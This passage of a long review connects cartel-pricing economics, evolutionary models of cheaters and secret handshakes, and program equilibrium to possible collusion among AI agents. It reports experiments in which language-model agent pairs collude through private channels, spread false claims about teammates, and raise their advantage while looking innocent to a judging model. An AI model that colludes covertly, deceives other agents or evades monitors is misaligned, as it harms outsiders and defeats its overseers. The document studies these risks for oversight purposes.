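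- Damages accumulate according to X_t = βX_{t−1} + γx(P_t). Here x is the overcharge, the cartel's price less the competitive price, times the quantity sold, and γ is the multiple of it that the firm must pay. Old evidence fades, so only a fraction β of yesterday's damages carries over.
- Detection also brings a fixed fine F, which does not depend on the price, and it ends collusion for good.
- No member may want to defect. In every period, the expected value of continuing must be at least as great as the profit from undercutting once, followed by the value of life after the cartel, when an investigator may still uncover the past.

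In the two-seller example from the start, each seller sold five chargers a day at £11 when the competitive price was £10, an overcharge of £5 a day. With β at 0.75 and γ at 1, each seller's hidden liability would be £5 after the first day and £8.75 after the second, and would level off near £20.

Harrington solved the model on a computer for 32 sets of assumptions, and a cartel formed in 26 of them. In the benchmark case, four firms start at a competitive price of 20, and the monopoly price is 50. The cartel raises its price to 37 over 13 periods and stays there. It moves gradually because the risk of detection grows with the square of the price change. It stops at 37 because a higher price would tempt members to defect. Without that temptation, it would have raised the price to 46.

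Under some assumptions the price rises and then falls. In one case it climbs from 20 to more than 45 in ten periods, then drops by about a tenth of that increase. A lower price earns less and does not reduce the risk of detection, so the cartel must be cutting it to keep members from defecting. As damages build up, each member has more to lose if the cartel is discovered. If cheating would end the cartel and make discovery less likely, this growing liability makes cheating more attractive. Whether this happens depends largely on how buyers react to falling prices. If a price war would itself arouse suspicion, the growing liability discourages cheating, and the price never needs to come down.

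The number of firms and their patience also affect the price path. More patient cartels raise their prices more slowly but end up charging more. A two-firm cartel takes over 30 periods to raise its price from 33 to 45, whereas the four-firm cartel makes a larger increase in less than half the time. The four-firm cartel starts from a lower price, so it gains more from each step.

The assumption that buyers notice price changes more than price levels has indirect support. In *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005), which leaves defection aside, Harrington first tried a model in which detection depended only on the price level. In that model, the cartel's price jumped and then drifted down, which does not match the records of cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine. Those cartels were discovered, however, and undiscovered ones may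 have priced differently.

### How penalties can hold a cartel together

Penalties often make collusion less attractive. Harrington finds that antitrust law lowers the cartel's price in every period if the chance of detection is the same whatever the price. But if detection depends only on price changes, the law can eventually lead to higher prices than there would be without it.

The two charger sellers can show why. Each earned £15 a day at £11, could make £20 once by undercutting, and would earn £10 a day afterwards. Staying in line was worthwhile when the discount factor δ was at least 0.5. Now suppose that steady prices attract no attention, but that a price war has an even chance of exposing the past collusion on the following day, at a cost of £20 to each seller. Cheating now carries an extra expected cost of £10 a day later, while loyalty costs nothing extra. Staying in line is worthwhile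 if

15/(1 − δ) ≥ 20 + 10δ/(1 − δ) − 10δ,

which holds for any δ of about 0.29 or more. Sellers too impatient to collude without the law can collude with it.

The effect is strongest when a stable cartel runs no risk of detection. If an informer might expose it at any time, penalties also reduce the value of continuing to collude, and their overall effect on stability is uncertain. Harrington expects the result to hold as long as a price war is more likely to lead to detection than continued collusion is. He adds that the law may still lower prices early on, while the cartel is raising them gradually.

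The form of the penalty also affects the cartel's price. In the 2005 paper, Harrington shows that higher damages and a greater chance of detection lower the price the cartel eventually settles on, but fixed fines have no effect on it. Once the price has stopped moving, the expected fine is the same whether the cartel charges £11 or £12, so the fine gives it no reason to prefer £11. A stricter definition of the competitive price can even lead the cartel to charge more. If a court calculates the overcharge from a lower benchmark, the cartel owes more on each unit sold, and it can reduce what it owes by raising the price and selling fewer units.

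*Cartel pricing dynamics with cost variability and endogenous buyer detection* (Harrington and Chen, 2006) replaces the fixed detection formula with buyers who learn from past prices and become suspicious when recent changes look improbable. The cartel first raises its price with little regard to cost. Later it responds to costs, but less and more slowly than competing firms or an ordinary monopolist would. An unusually steady price may therefore be a sign of collusion, although whether a monitor could distinguish it from the steady prices of honest firms is a separate statistical question.

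### An authority that cannot see costs

Harrington's firms know how suspicion works and plan around it, while the investigator has no strategy. Besanko and Spulber (1989), in *Antitrust Enforcement under Asymmetric Information*, give the authority a strategy but assume it doesn't know the firms' costs, so it cannot distinguish an honest industry with high costs from a cartel with low ones.

Suppose honest charger sellers always add £2 to their cost. They charge £10 when a charger costs £8 and £8 when it costs £6. A cartel that charges £10 when the cost is £6 doubles its margin, but its price matches that of honest sellers with high costs. If an authority always sued at £10, it would sometimes sue innocent sellers, but if it never did, the cartel could safely charge that price. In Besanko and Spulber's model, where enforcement is costly, the authority commits in advance to a probability of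 suing at each price. The cartel responds by lowering its markup to reduce the risk of prosecution.

Some collusion survives this policy. Besanko and Spulber find that firms' hidden costs can be a significant reason to tolerate some of it, even where price fixing is illegal in itself. *The Optimal Enforcement of Antitrust Law* reaches a similar result even when enforcement costs nothing. The authority wants low-cost cartels to charge less than high-cost ones. Because it can't reward low-cost cartels with a negative penalty, it has to let them keep a profit margin, and it may leave a high-cost cartel free to collude fully.

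A coalition may be able to deter newcomers and avoid an authority's suspicion with the same moderate price, but whether limit pricing does both depends on what the newcomer is unsure about. If the newcomer fears a low-cost rival, as in Milgrom and Roberts, a low price discourages entry and also lowers the risk of a lawsuit. If the uncertainty is about a cost common to the industry, as in Harrington's 1987 model, the high price that keeps newcomers out is also the one most likely to alarm an authority.

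### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

AI agents may be able to make commitments more easily than firms can. If an agent can show others its code, a possibility the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda considers, outsiders might believe its promise to keep output high even when cutting output would be more profitable. But the promise is credible only if the agent's owner can't change the code afterwards. The coalition must also be able to fix its quantity in advance, which is plausible for stock or reserved computing capacity but much less so for a digital product that an agent can copy at will.

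Limit pricing looks weaker, because it works only if entry is expensive. In the example, the newcomer stayed away from a low-cost seller because it expected to earn £18 after spending £30. If setting up another selling agent cost £5, the newcomer would enter against either type of seller, and no first-period price would keep it out. Signalling also works only if the newcomer doesn't know its rival's costs and draws the right conclusion from the price. An agent built on the same model as its rivals, and buying from the same suppliers, may already know their costs. An agent built on a language model also may not update its beliefs as the theory requires.

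Harrington assumes that every member sees every other member's price. This suits online agents well, since they can check prices constantly. But his investigators are mostly buyers with other work to do, and their suspicions depend only on recent prices. He cites Hay and Kelley, who traced 13 of 49 price-fixing cases to complaints from customers or public agencies. The antitrust authorities mostly waited for leads. An AI monitor could keep the full price history and examine it continuously, and a coalition that planned for buyers who consider only recent prices would then misjudge its risk.

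This difference also affects which model to use. Harrington advised against treating detection as a strategic game, because authorities did not go looking for cartels. Harrington and Chen add that buyers cannot be expected to know how a cartel prices when economists are still working it out. Both objections are weaker for a monitor that is built to look for collusion and can be trained on simulated cartels. Besanko and Spulber's model, in which an authority chooses its policy in advance, may therefore describe AI oversight better than it described the antitrust enforcement of its day.

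Collusion can also be hard to prove. Harrington assumes that investigators will find decisive evidence in the cartel's meetings and documents. Agents that coordinate through messages may leave an even fuller record, but agents that collude tacitly may leave no evidence except their prices, so an investigation could end without a conviction.

Penalties are perhaps the least certain part of the analogy. Damages and fines fall on an agent's owner, and they affect the agent's behaviour only if its instructions or training make it consider them. An agent that ignores penalties will not keep its price down to avoid a fine, but it also will not stay in the coalition to avoid exposure. An agent that considers them could show Harrington's perverse effect. If its monitor reacts mainly to sudden changes in behaviour, leaving the coalition may be riskier than staying. Harrington suggests further work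 on leniency programmes, which spare the first cartel member to report from government penalties. A similar rule for agents would make leaving less risky, provided that the agent could report the coalition before its own change in behaviour led to detection.

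## The case that cheaters limit themselves, unless they recognise each other

The sellers in the economic models work out which strategy is most profitable and then follow it. Evolutionary theory assumes only that more successful strategies become more common. In nature, this happens because successful organisms leave more offspring. Among software agents, it could happen because owners copy the agents that performed best. Biologists call an individual a cheater if it benefits from others' cooperation without contributing its share. Cheaters need others to exploit, so cheating may become less successful as it spreads, depending on who meets whom and how the victims respond. Cheaters that can recognise each other may escape this limit altogether.

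### When cheating pays less as it spreads

Frequency dependence means a strategy's success depends on how common it is in the population. The dependence is negative if the strategy does worse as it spreads, and positive if it does better. Negative frequency dependence can hold cheaters at a fixed share of the population, provided they become more common when below that share and less common when above it.

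Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007), in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*, asked when microbes should show this pattern. They started from a 1964 result by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who found that the advantage of cooperating with relatives does not depend on how common cooperators are. When cheaters are rare, they have more cooperators to exploit, but cooperators also benefit from having more cooperators around them, and in the simplest case the two effects cancel.

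In one of their examples, microbes release a substance that helps every cell nearby grow. A cooperator makes one unit of it, which halves its own growth, and a cheater makes none. Each cell's growth is also proportional to the amount of the substance around it. If everything mixes freely, all cells have the same amount around them, so cheaters grow twice as fast as cooperators whether they make up 1% or 99% of the population. They keep spreading until no cooperators are left.

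The outcome changes if cooperators get more than an equal share of what they make, for instance because related cells stay close together. Let r measure this clustering, from 0 for free mixing to 1 for complete separation, and let p be the cheaters' share of the population. A cheater then has (1 − r)(1 − p) units around it, and a cooperator has r units more. A cheater's growth divided by a cooperator's is

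v = 2(1 − r)(1 − p)/[r + (1 − r)(1 − p)].

If r is 0.2, cheaters grow about 1.6 times as fast as cooperators when they are very rare, equally fast when they make up 75% of the population, and 0.57 times as fast when they make up 90%. They therefore stop spreading at 75%, when they are already a large majority. If r is 0.5 or more, they cannot spread even when they are rare.

Cheaters can also suffer from the damage they do to the whole population. If a population full of cheaters stops growing sooner, they have less time to pull ahead. Suppose cheaters grow faster than cooperators by b per unit of time, and growth lasts for T units. The ratio of cheaters to cooperators then rises by a factor of e^(bT). With b at 0.1, the factor is 2.7 if growth lasts ten units and 1.2 if it lasts two. Cheaters in this model spread more slowly as they become common, but their share never shrinks, because the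 factor never falls below 1. Negative frequency dependence therefore does not by itself guarantee that any cooperators survive.

Third, cheaters can limit themselves when a task succeeds only if enough individuals contribute. *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* (Patel, Raymond and colleagues, 2019) models a bacterium that invades insects by making a toxin that perforates the gut. Below a threshold amount the toxin achieves almost nothing, and any toxin beyond the threshold is wasted. As cheaters spread, more groups fall short of the threshold. This hurts cheaters more than cooperators, because a cooperator's own toxin always brings its group a little closer to the threshold. Larger groups help cheaters, because a large group will probably contain enough toxin-makers to reach the threshold without them.

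### Cheaters in the laboratory

Ross-Gillespie and colleagues tested the growth mechanism with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. This bacterium releases siderophores, molecules that collect iron from the surroundings, which any nearby cell can then use. The researchers took three pairs of strains, each with a cooperator and a cheater, a mutant that did not make the siderophore. They mixed each pair at five ratios, from one cheater per thousand cooperators to a hundred cheaters per cooperator, and shook the vials to prevent clustering.

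In all three pairs, cheaters that were more common at the start had gained less after 24 hours. Mixtures that began with mostly cheaters reached about a tenth of the density of those that began with very few. In another experiment with one pair, the cheaters' starting share affected their gains much less after six hours than after 24, as one would expect if cheaters need time to pull ahead.

When cheaters were common, they did worse than cooperators in only one pair. In the other two, they did at least as well as cooperators even when outnumbering them a hundred to one. Ross-Gillespie and colleagues expect cheaters of this kind to take over eventually, unless groups compete with one another and those with more cooperators win.

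An experiment with a related species, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, found the opposite of self-limitation. In *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012) mixed cooperators with siderophore cheats. The cheats made up between 0.01% and 50% of the cells at the start. In a 48-hour test, they increased their share whether they started at 0.01% or at 50%. The researchers then let 12 populations of each mixture evolve for about 40 generations, moving 1% of the cells to fresh food every two days, and exposed half the populations to a virus.

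Over this longer period, cheats did better the more common they had been at the start. In the populations without the virus, they declined if they began at 0.1% or less and spread if they began at high frequencies. The bacteria were adapting to unfamiliar food, and a helpful mutation was more likely to arise in the more numerous type. When a cooperator gained one, its descendants displaced the rare cheats, even though cheating itself was still an advantage. The virus reduced the cheats' success further. A later model, in *The mode of host–parasite interaction shapes coevolutionary dynamics*, is consistent with this result. In it, the more cooperation reduces fitness, the larger the initial majority cooperators need to survive.

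This mechanism may help explain why cheats are uncommon in the wild. Morgan and colleagues cite a survey in which only eight of 345 natural samples of *P. aeruginosa* were siderophore cheats. The mechanism probably gives less protection against a small coalition of AI agents, because it requires improvements to stay within the type where they arise, and the owner of a colluding agent can install the same software update as everybody else.

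*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) tested the effect of clustering directly in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, whose colonies can fuse and share their cell nuclei. A nucleus cheats if it contributes little to the colony's growth but gets into more than its share of the spores. In eight lines the colonies could fuse, so unrelated nuclei soon shared a colony. In eight others a mutation prevented fusion, so a cheating nucleus mostly harmed the close relatives in its own colony.

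After 31 rounds of growth and transfer, spore production had fallen in all eight lines that could fuse, on average to a third of the original level, and all eight contained cheaters. Spore production had not changed significantly in the lines that could not fuse. When grown alone, one type of cheater produced about 64 times fewer spores than its ancestor, and another about seven times fewer. Cheaters succeeded in competition mainly by reducing their rivals' spore production and only slightly by raising their own.

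Bastiaans and colleagues continued the experiment for another ten rounds. Seven of the eight lines still contained both cheaters and cooperators, but cheaters had completely taken over the eighth. Competition tests on two lines matched these outcomes. In the mixed line tested, the cheater had an advantage only when rare and a clear disadvantage when common. In the line that cheaters took over, they had an advantage at every frequency. The researchers could not establish why the two lines differed, but suggest that cooperators in some lines may have evolved resistance.

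The cheaters' share may also never settle. Liu, Wild and West (2023), in *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics*, found that frequency dependence alone leads to a steady mixture in their model. Cycles appear if cheaters do better in crowded populations and something regularly thins the population out, because cooperators gain share after each thinning and lose it again as the population recovers. Virologists call such cycles, which are common in virus cultures, the von Magnus effect. A single measurement of the cheaters' share could therefore catch it at a high or low point.

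### Deception that becomes easier to spot

Bacterial cheats simply fail to contribute. More sophisticated cheats can hide what they do, and cooperators can refuse to help anyone they recognise as a cheat. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled a contest between three strategies:

- A conditional cooperator tries to help only those who help others.
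- A tactical deceiver never helps but hides the fact, at a cost of d per round.
- An open defector never helps and hides nothing. (McNally and Jackson call it an honest defector.)

Helping costs the giver c and is worth b to the recipient. A conditional cooperator makes mistakes, so it helps an open defector in a proportion s of their meetings. It also fails to recognise a deceiver with probability q. It therefore helps a deceiver in a proportion f of their meetings, where f = q + s − qs. If x_C, x_T and x_H are the population shares of cooperators, deceivers and open defectors, their average payoffs per round are:

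- conditional cooperator: (b − c)x_C − cf·x_T − cs·x_H
- tactical deceiver: bf·x_C − d
- open defector: bs·x_C

McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2. Suppose deception lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 per round. In a population made up only of conditional cooperators, each earns 1.00 per round. If deceivers escape recognition a constant 80% of the time, the first deceiver earns 1.16, and deceivers spread until no cooperators are left. Deceivers then still lose 0.1 per round but have no one left to exploit, so open defectors replace them and all cooperation ends. If deceivers escape recognition only half the time, the first one earns 0.80 and deception does not spread. A constant chance of detection therefore produces one of these two outcomes and no stable mixture of cooperators and deceivers.

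A stable mixture is possible if cooperators detect deception more easily as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson use the simplest version, where the chance of fooling a cooperator equals the share of the population that isn't deceiving, or q = 1 − x_T. The table below gives the resulting payoffs in a population of cooperators and deceivers. The last column gives what a single open defector would earn if it entered.

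| Deceivers' share | Chance of fooling a cooperator | Cooperator earns | Deceiver earns | Open defector would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Deceivers become more common when they make up a quarter of the population and less common when they make up three quarters, so the population settles at half and half. Open defectors cannot enter at that point. Deception has limited its own spread, but everyone now earns about a third of what cooperators earned before deceivers appeared.

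The mixture also requires deception to lower the deceiver's own payoff by a fair amount. With these numbers, if the reduction is less than 0.05 per round, deceivers do better than cooperators at every frequency and cooperation collapses as before. The reduction may be that small for software agents, because a false report can take almost no effort to produce. The model also assumes that detection improves as deceivers become more common. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators would learn to spot deceivers by meeting more of them, which is plausible for an animal, or for a monitor that its operators keep retraining. A monitor with a fixed detection rate corresponds to the version of the model that has no stable mixture.

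McNally and Jackson looked for the link between cooperation and deception in 24 species of primates. They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Higher-scoring species had more recorded cases of deception, even after allowing for brain structure and how much researchers had studied each species. Most of these records are anecdotes, so McNally and Jackson treat the result only as initial support.

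### Moving on before the cover is blown

Cooperators can detect a cheat only if they, or others who warn them, have dealt with it before. Lee Dugatkin's 1992 paper *The Evolution of the "Con Artist"*, which The Independent's *Ivory Towers* summarises, considers a cheat that avoids detection by travelling. Dugatkin simulated a large population divided into patches. Most individuals play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying their partner's last move. The con artist always defects. It does well on arriving in a patch, earns less as its behaviour becomes known, and can then move to a patch where nobody knows it.

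Con artists depend on a supply of trusting strangers, but in the simulation they often grew beyond a small minority. Their success depends on how common they are, but Dugatkin concludes that if they can invade at all, they "usually equilibrate as the majority strategy", meaning that the population settles with most individuals cheating. Sometimes a con artist even did best by staying in one patch. An AI agent can move on more easily than a human swindler if a marketplace lets it open a new account. Records that follow an agent from one account to the next would remove much of this advantage.

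### The secret handshake

Cheaters in all these models also cheat each other. As they spread, they meet each other more often and waste more of their encounters. They avoid this waste if they can recognise each other and cooperate only among themselves.

*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) introduced a mutant of this kind, which became known as the secret handshake. The mutant sends a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff, and looks for the same signal in everyone it meets. Robson used it to show how a population could escape from a bad equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A lone cooperator therefore gets 0 in a population where everyone else defects, but signallers can cooperate with each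 other and defect against the rest. If they make up a share x of the population, they average 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x, which is more than the 1 point everyone else still gets, however small x is.

The same device can serve exploitation if the outsiders are cooperative. Let everyone outside the coalition cooperate unconditionally. A member gets 3 from other members and 5 from outsiders, and an outsider gets 0 from members and 3 from other outsiders. Their average payoffs are:

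- member: 3x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 2x
- unconditional cooperator: 3(1 − x)

A member leads an outsider by 2 + x. Ordinary defectors, who get only 1 point from each other, would lead by 2 − x.

| Coalition's share | Member earns | Outsider earns | Member's lead | Lead of ordinary defectors with the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
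| 90% | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Members earn less as the coalition spreads, because they have fewer outsiders to exploit. But outsiders' earnings fall faster, so the coalition's lead grows with its size, while ordinary defectors' lead shrinks as they spread. Nothing in this example stops the coalition from taking over. If it took over, every meeting would be between members, so everyone would cooperate and earn 3 points again, but the outsiders displaced along the way would have borne the losses.

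These figures depend heavily on outsiders continuing to cooperate with members that exploit them. If pairs instead play many rounds and outsiders use tit-for-tat, an outsider loses to a member once and then defects against it, so both get about 1 point per round from then on. With a coalition share of x, members average about 1 + 2x points per round and outsiders about 3 − 2x. At a 30% share, members would earn about 1.6 and outsiders about 2.4. Members would out-earn outsiders only if the coalition made up more than half the population, though that threshold may differ if honest agents report cheats to a monitor instead of retaliating. Recognition therefore helps a small coalition most where outsiders cannot tell who has cheated them or have no way to respond.

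### Forging the signal

A coalition held together by a signal can itself be exploited by mimics, which give the signal and then defect against everyone. While mimics are rare, a mimic gets 5 points from members and outsiders alike, and members earn 5 − 2x, where x is the coalition's share of the population. The mimic's lead is therefore 2x, which is close to zero when the coalition is tiny and largest when it has taken over.

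Suppose the coalition has replaced every outsider and a share m of the population are mimics. Mimics earn 5 − 4m and members earn 3(1 − m), which is always less, so mimics spread until everybody gives the signal, nobody cooperates, and each agent earns 1 point again. A mutant with a new signal can then restart the process, as in Robson's original example. *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* studies this kind of process in a repeated game with a costly signal, and finds that cooperation still occurs for a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare.

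In long games, members can protect themselves by checking that a partner who gave the signal keeps cooperating. Over 200 rounds, a mimic that defects at once gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, or 204 in total, while two loyal members get 600 each. A mimic does much better if members meet only briefly, or if it can return under a new name. An honest agent that has learned the signal could also pose as a member to report the others.

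### A team wins a tournament

In 2004, organisers recreated a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had run two decades earlier. Each entry was a program that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above, against every other entry. Tit-for-tat had won Axelrod's tournaments. The new rules allowed researchers to enter more than one program, and one version added noise that sometimes changed a program's move.

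A team from the University of Southampton won the Prisoner's Dilemma competition. The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), described the entry as a solution that let agents collude instead of competing. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains that the programs could not communicate outside the game, so each opened with a fixed sequence of moves that the others would recognise. Ordinary members then cooperated with each other and defected against outsiders. When they met their team's leader, they cooperated while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member none. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

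Rogers and colleagues tested such teams against 18 other strategies in simulated tournaments where each move had a one in ten chance of going wrong. The table shows average points per round.

| Team size | Tournaments won by the team | Leader | Ordinary members | Best outsider | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 2.34 | 2.22 | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 86% | 2.43 | 2.25 | 2.30 | 1.93 |
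| 4 | 92% | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.26 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 96% | 2.57 | 2.29 | 2.22 | 1.82 |

A team of three made up only a seventh of the population, but it won 86% of the tournaments with noise. Outsiders' scores fell as the team grew, and the unconditional cooperator's fell most. In teams of four or five, even the members that sacrificed themselves for the leader beat every outsider. Noise partly explains the team's success. Two tit-for-tat players fall into a series of retaliations after one mistaken defection, but team members already know whom they are playing and ignore each other's mistakes. Without noise, the team of three won only 36% of the tournaments.

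These results are consistent with the tit-for-tat calculation above, in which a coalition needed more than half the population, because the Southampton team faced easier conditions. It needed only one member to finish first, and the other members could give up points to achieve that. Some of its opponents were easy to exploit, and the noise prevented the rest from cooperating reliably with each other.

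The team entered in 2004 was much larger in any case. Rogers and colleagues submitted four teams of 28 programs each. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered rival teams, report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that there were 223 participants, so Southampton's 112 made up just over half. In the league without noise, Southampton programs took the first three places. The winner scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the 100,611 scored by the best outsider, a program called GRIM. (Rogers and colleagues put the winning margin at 13%, without saying which league they mean.) GRIM cooperates until its opponent defects once and never cooperates again. Slany and Kienreich say it did well because many Southampton programs defected against every outsider, and GRIM wasted almost no moves trying to get them to cooperate.

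A team's size can matter more than the skill of its programs in such a contest. Slany and Kienreich had submitted a team with more than 10,000 copies of one supporting program, but the organisers admitted only one copy. Slany and Kienreich calculated that another 100 supporters would have raised their leader's score from 96,291 points to 196,291, well ahead of Southampton's best program. The following year the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Many more researchers entered teams, and teams took three of the top four places in the league without noise. Southampton won the noisy league again, by 5%.

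The Southampton programs also guarded against mimics. Each program kept checking that a supposed teammate cooperated as expected, allowing for the occasional mistake, and started defecting if it didn't. Leaders and ordinary members used different opening sequences, so a rival that met an ordinary member could not learn how to pass for a leader. Each pair of programs met only once, so a rival had little chance to learn anything in time. A mimic would have more chances to learn among agents that deal with each other every day.

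Other researchers proposed tournaments that remove low scorers round by round, expecting the team members who sacrifice themselves to be eliminated first and leave the leader without support. This mostly failed in the noisy game. When the organiser of a simulated tournament repeatedly removed the player with the lowest total so far, a team of three or more won every time, because the lowest scorers were outside the team.

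### Agents that read each other's code

A signal is only evidence of how an agent will behave, so a mimic can exploit it. Computer programs could in principle inspect the code that determines each other's behaviour. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, observes that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his model, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move.

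*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's proposal that both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both players then get 3 points. A player that submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1. This pair of programs is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it doesn't require repeated play, reputation or later punishment.

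In a mixed population, agents that use this program cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. The program works as a secret handshake that nobody can forge, because a mimic can pass for a member only by copying the whole program, which makes it cooperate with members like any other copy.

If programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, two that differ by a single blank line will defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. They study programs that simulate the opponent's program and respond to what it does, so they treat opponents that act alike the same way. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so at some point one has to act without simulating the other. For instance, a program might cooperate outright 5% of the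 time and otherwise copy what the other program does. The chain of simulations would then end after 20 steps on average, but the program would occasionally lose to a defector. A coalition that used such programs could include agents written by different people.

Tennenholtz's result covers much more than mutual cooperation, since broadly any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee for itself. The theory therefore shows which outcomes agents with readable code could sustain, but not which one they would choose. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* describes program equilibrium as an extreme example of what greater transparency and ability to commit can achieve.

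To make the verifiable promises that UK AISI envisages, AI agents would need a check that the code they show is the code that acts. In Tennenholtz's setting, the programs run on a shared device that ensures this. Companies that run agents on their own servers provide no such assurance, although a marketplace that hosted all its sellers' agents might. For agents built on language models, the check would also have to cover their instructions and tools. Two agents with the same model but different instructions may behave quite differently, so a matching model would not be enough to prove membership.

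*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which some agents built on language models could identify willing partners even without readable code. These partners have only a signal, not a binding promise, so either could still be a mimic. Readable code would remove that doubt, but it would also let honest agents refuse to deal with any program that treats its own copies better than everyone else.

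## Do AI agents gain by colluding against other agents?

Whom a coalition of AI agents harms depends largely on what the agents compete for. When they divide a fixed set of tasks or points, outsiders lose whatever the members take. When they sell the same good, a coalition that raises the price helps outsiders too, and buyers pay more. Most experiments so far study one of these two situations, and they give better evidence that coalitions harm someone than of how much the members gain.

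### Two agents against their teammates

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) places two potential colluders in teams that are supposed to cooperate. In the main experiment, six agents divide the work on a software project. They differ in their skills, costs and available hours, so each task, such as writing a feature or testing it, suits some of them better than others. The agents first discuss who should do what and then claim tasks. Their common goal is to maximize the team's score, which is the sum of their individual scores.

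In the baseline version, no agents have a private channel. In another version, the researchers open a private channel between two agents but give them no reason to favour themselves. In further versions, they also tell the pair to maximise its joint score, sometimes advising it to deceive and manipulate the other agents.

A fixed formula determines every score, so the researchers can calculate how much better each agent could have done. An agent's regret is the difference between the best score it could have reached, given what everyone else chose, and the score it got:

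regret_i = max_y r_i(y, x_−i) − r_i(x_i, x_−i).

Here r_i is the agent's score, x_i is its actual choice, y is any choice it could have made, and x_−i is the other agents' choices. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average regret. Suppose the two members fall short of their best possible scores by 0 and 1 points, and the four outsiders by 1, 2, 2 and 3. The average regrets are 0.5 for members and 2 for outsiders, so the coalition advantage is 1.5.

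This measure can miss some of the harm. An outsider that loses its best task to the coalition has no regret if it then makes the best choice from what is left. It therefore helps to look also at overall regret, which is the share of the best possible team score that the team failed to reach.

Nakamura and colleagues ran the experiment with six models, using the same model for all the agents in each run. One of the six, GPT-4o-Mini, also served as the judge, reading the messages from all the runs and rating them for signs of collusion. The table compares its ratings with the change in the coalition advantage after the private channel opened.

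| Models | More signs of collusion in messages | Higher coalition advantage | Name for the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-Mini | Yes | Yes | Direct collusion |
| Kimi K2 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | No | Attempted collusion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-Mini | No | Yes | Hidden collusion |

The GPT-4.1-Mini pair raised its coalition advantage by 18.5% over the baseline while its messages looked innocent to the judge. Coalition advantage is the gap between the pair and its teammates, so the pair did not necessarily score 18.5% more points. The increase doesn't prove that the pair had a plan, because a private channel helps two agents avoid claiming the same task, and this alone could put them ahead of teammates who have only the public discussion. The judge was also a small, cheap model that may have missed hints a better one would catch.

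The pair of Kimi agents plotted but gained little. One of them, without any instruction to collude, wrote privately that it would claim a task a teammate had just chosen, so that the teammate would move to a different one. To test whether other agents had taken the good tasks first, Nakamura and colleagues let the pair choose before everyone else. The pair's results did not improve significantly, even though better tasks were available. A coalition can therefore write incriminating messages while doing almost no damage. Instructions to deceive didn't help either, since a Kimi pair told only to maximise its joint score gained a larger advantage than a pair that was also told to deceive.

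A coalition's success can depend more on who belongs to it than on how many members it has. In a simulated group of hospitals, most agents each schedule patients for one department, and a single agent called the provisioner distributes shared supplies such as anaesthetics. The researchers instructed some of the agents to favour themselves. Coalitions that included the provisioner did better than the outsiders while the hospitals' total performance stayed at its normal level, so an operator who checked only the total would have missed the collusion. Coalitions of departments alone often failed because they could manipulate little besides the schedule. The price-leadership model cannot show this difference because it treats all sellers as identical.

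Members can also use the public discussion to influence outsiders. In the software task, pairs tried presenting a poor choice as helpful advice, claiming to be the organiser, or offering a favour and asking for one back. All three usually brought the members closer to their best possible scores. The bolder two sometimes backfired because both members went after the same attractive task. In a separate meeting-scheduling task, several colluders repeated the same false claim about one victim, such as that it was away on a trip all week. The others' belief in the claim rose roughly with the number of liars, but the group's total score fell much less.

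### Two players against the rest of the table

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, by Xijie Zeng and Frank Rudzicz, lets agents choose whether to accept a tool for colluding, whereas the agents in *Colosseum* were not asked whether they wanted a private channel. One of four players in a game is offered a tool that it can share with one partner, either a private messaging channel or a series of strategic hints that only the pair can see. The offer openly describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The agent can refuse without penalty, and the tool works only if the chosen partner also agrees.

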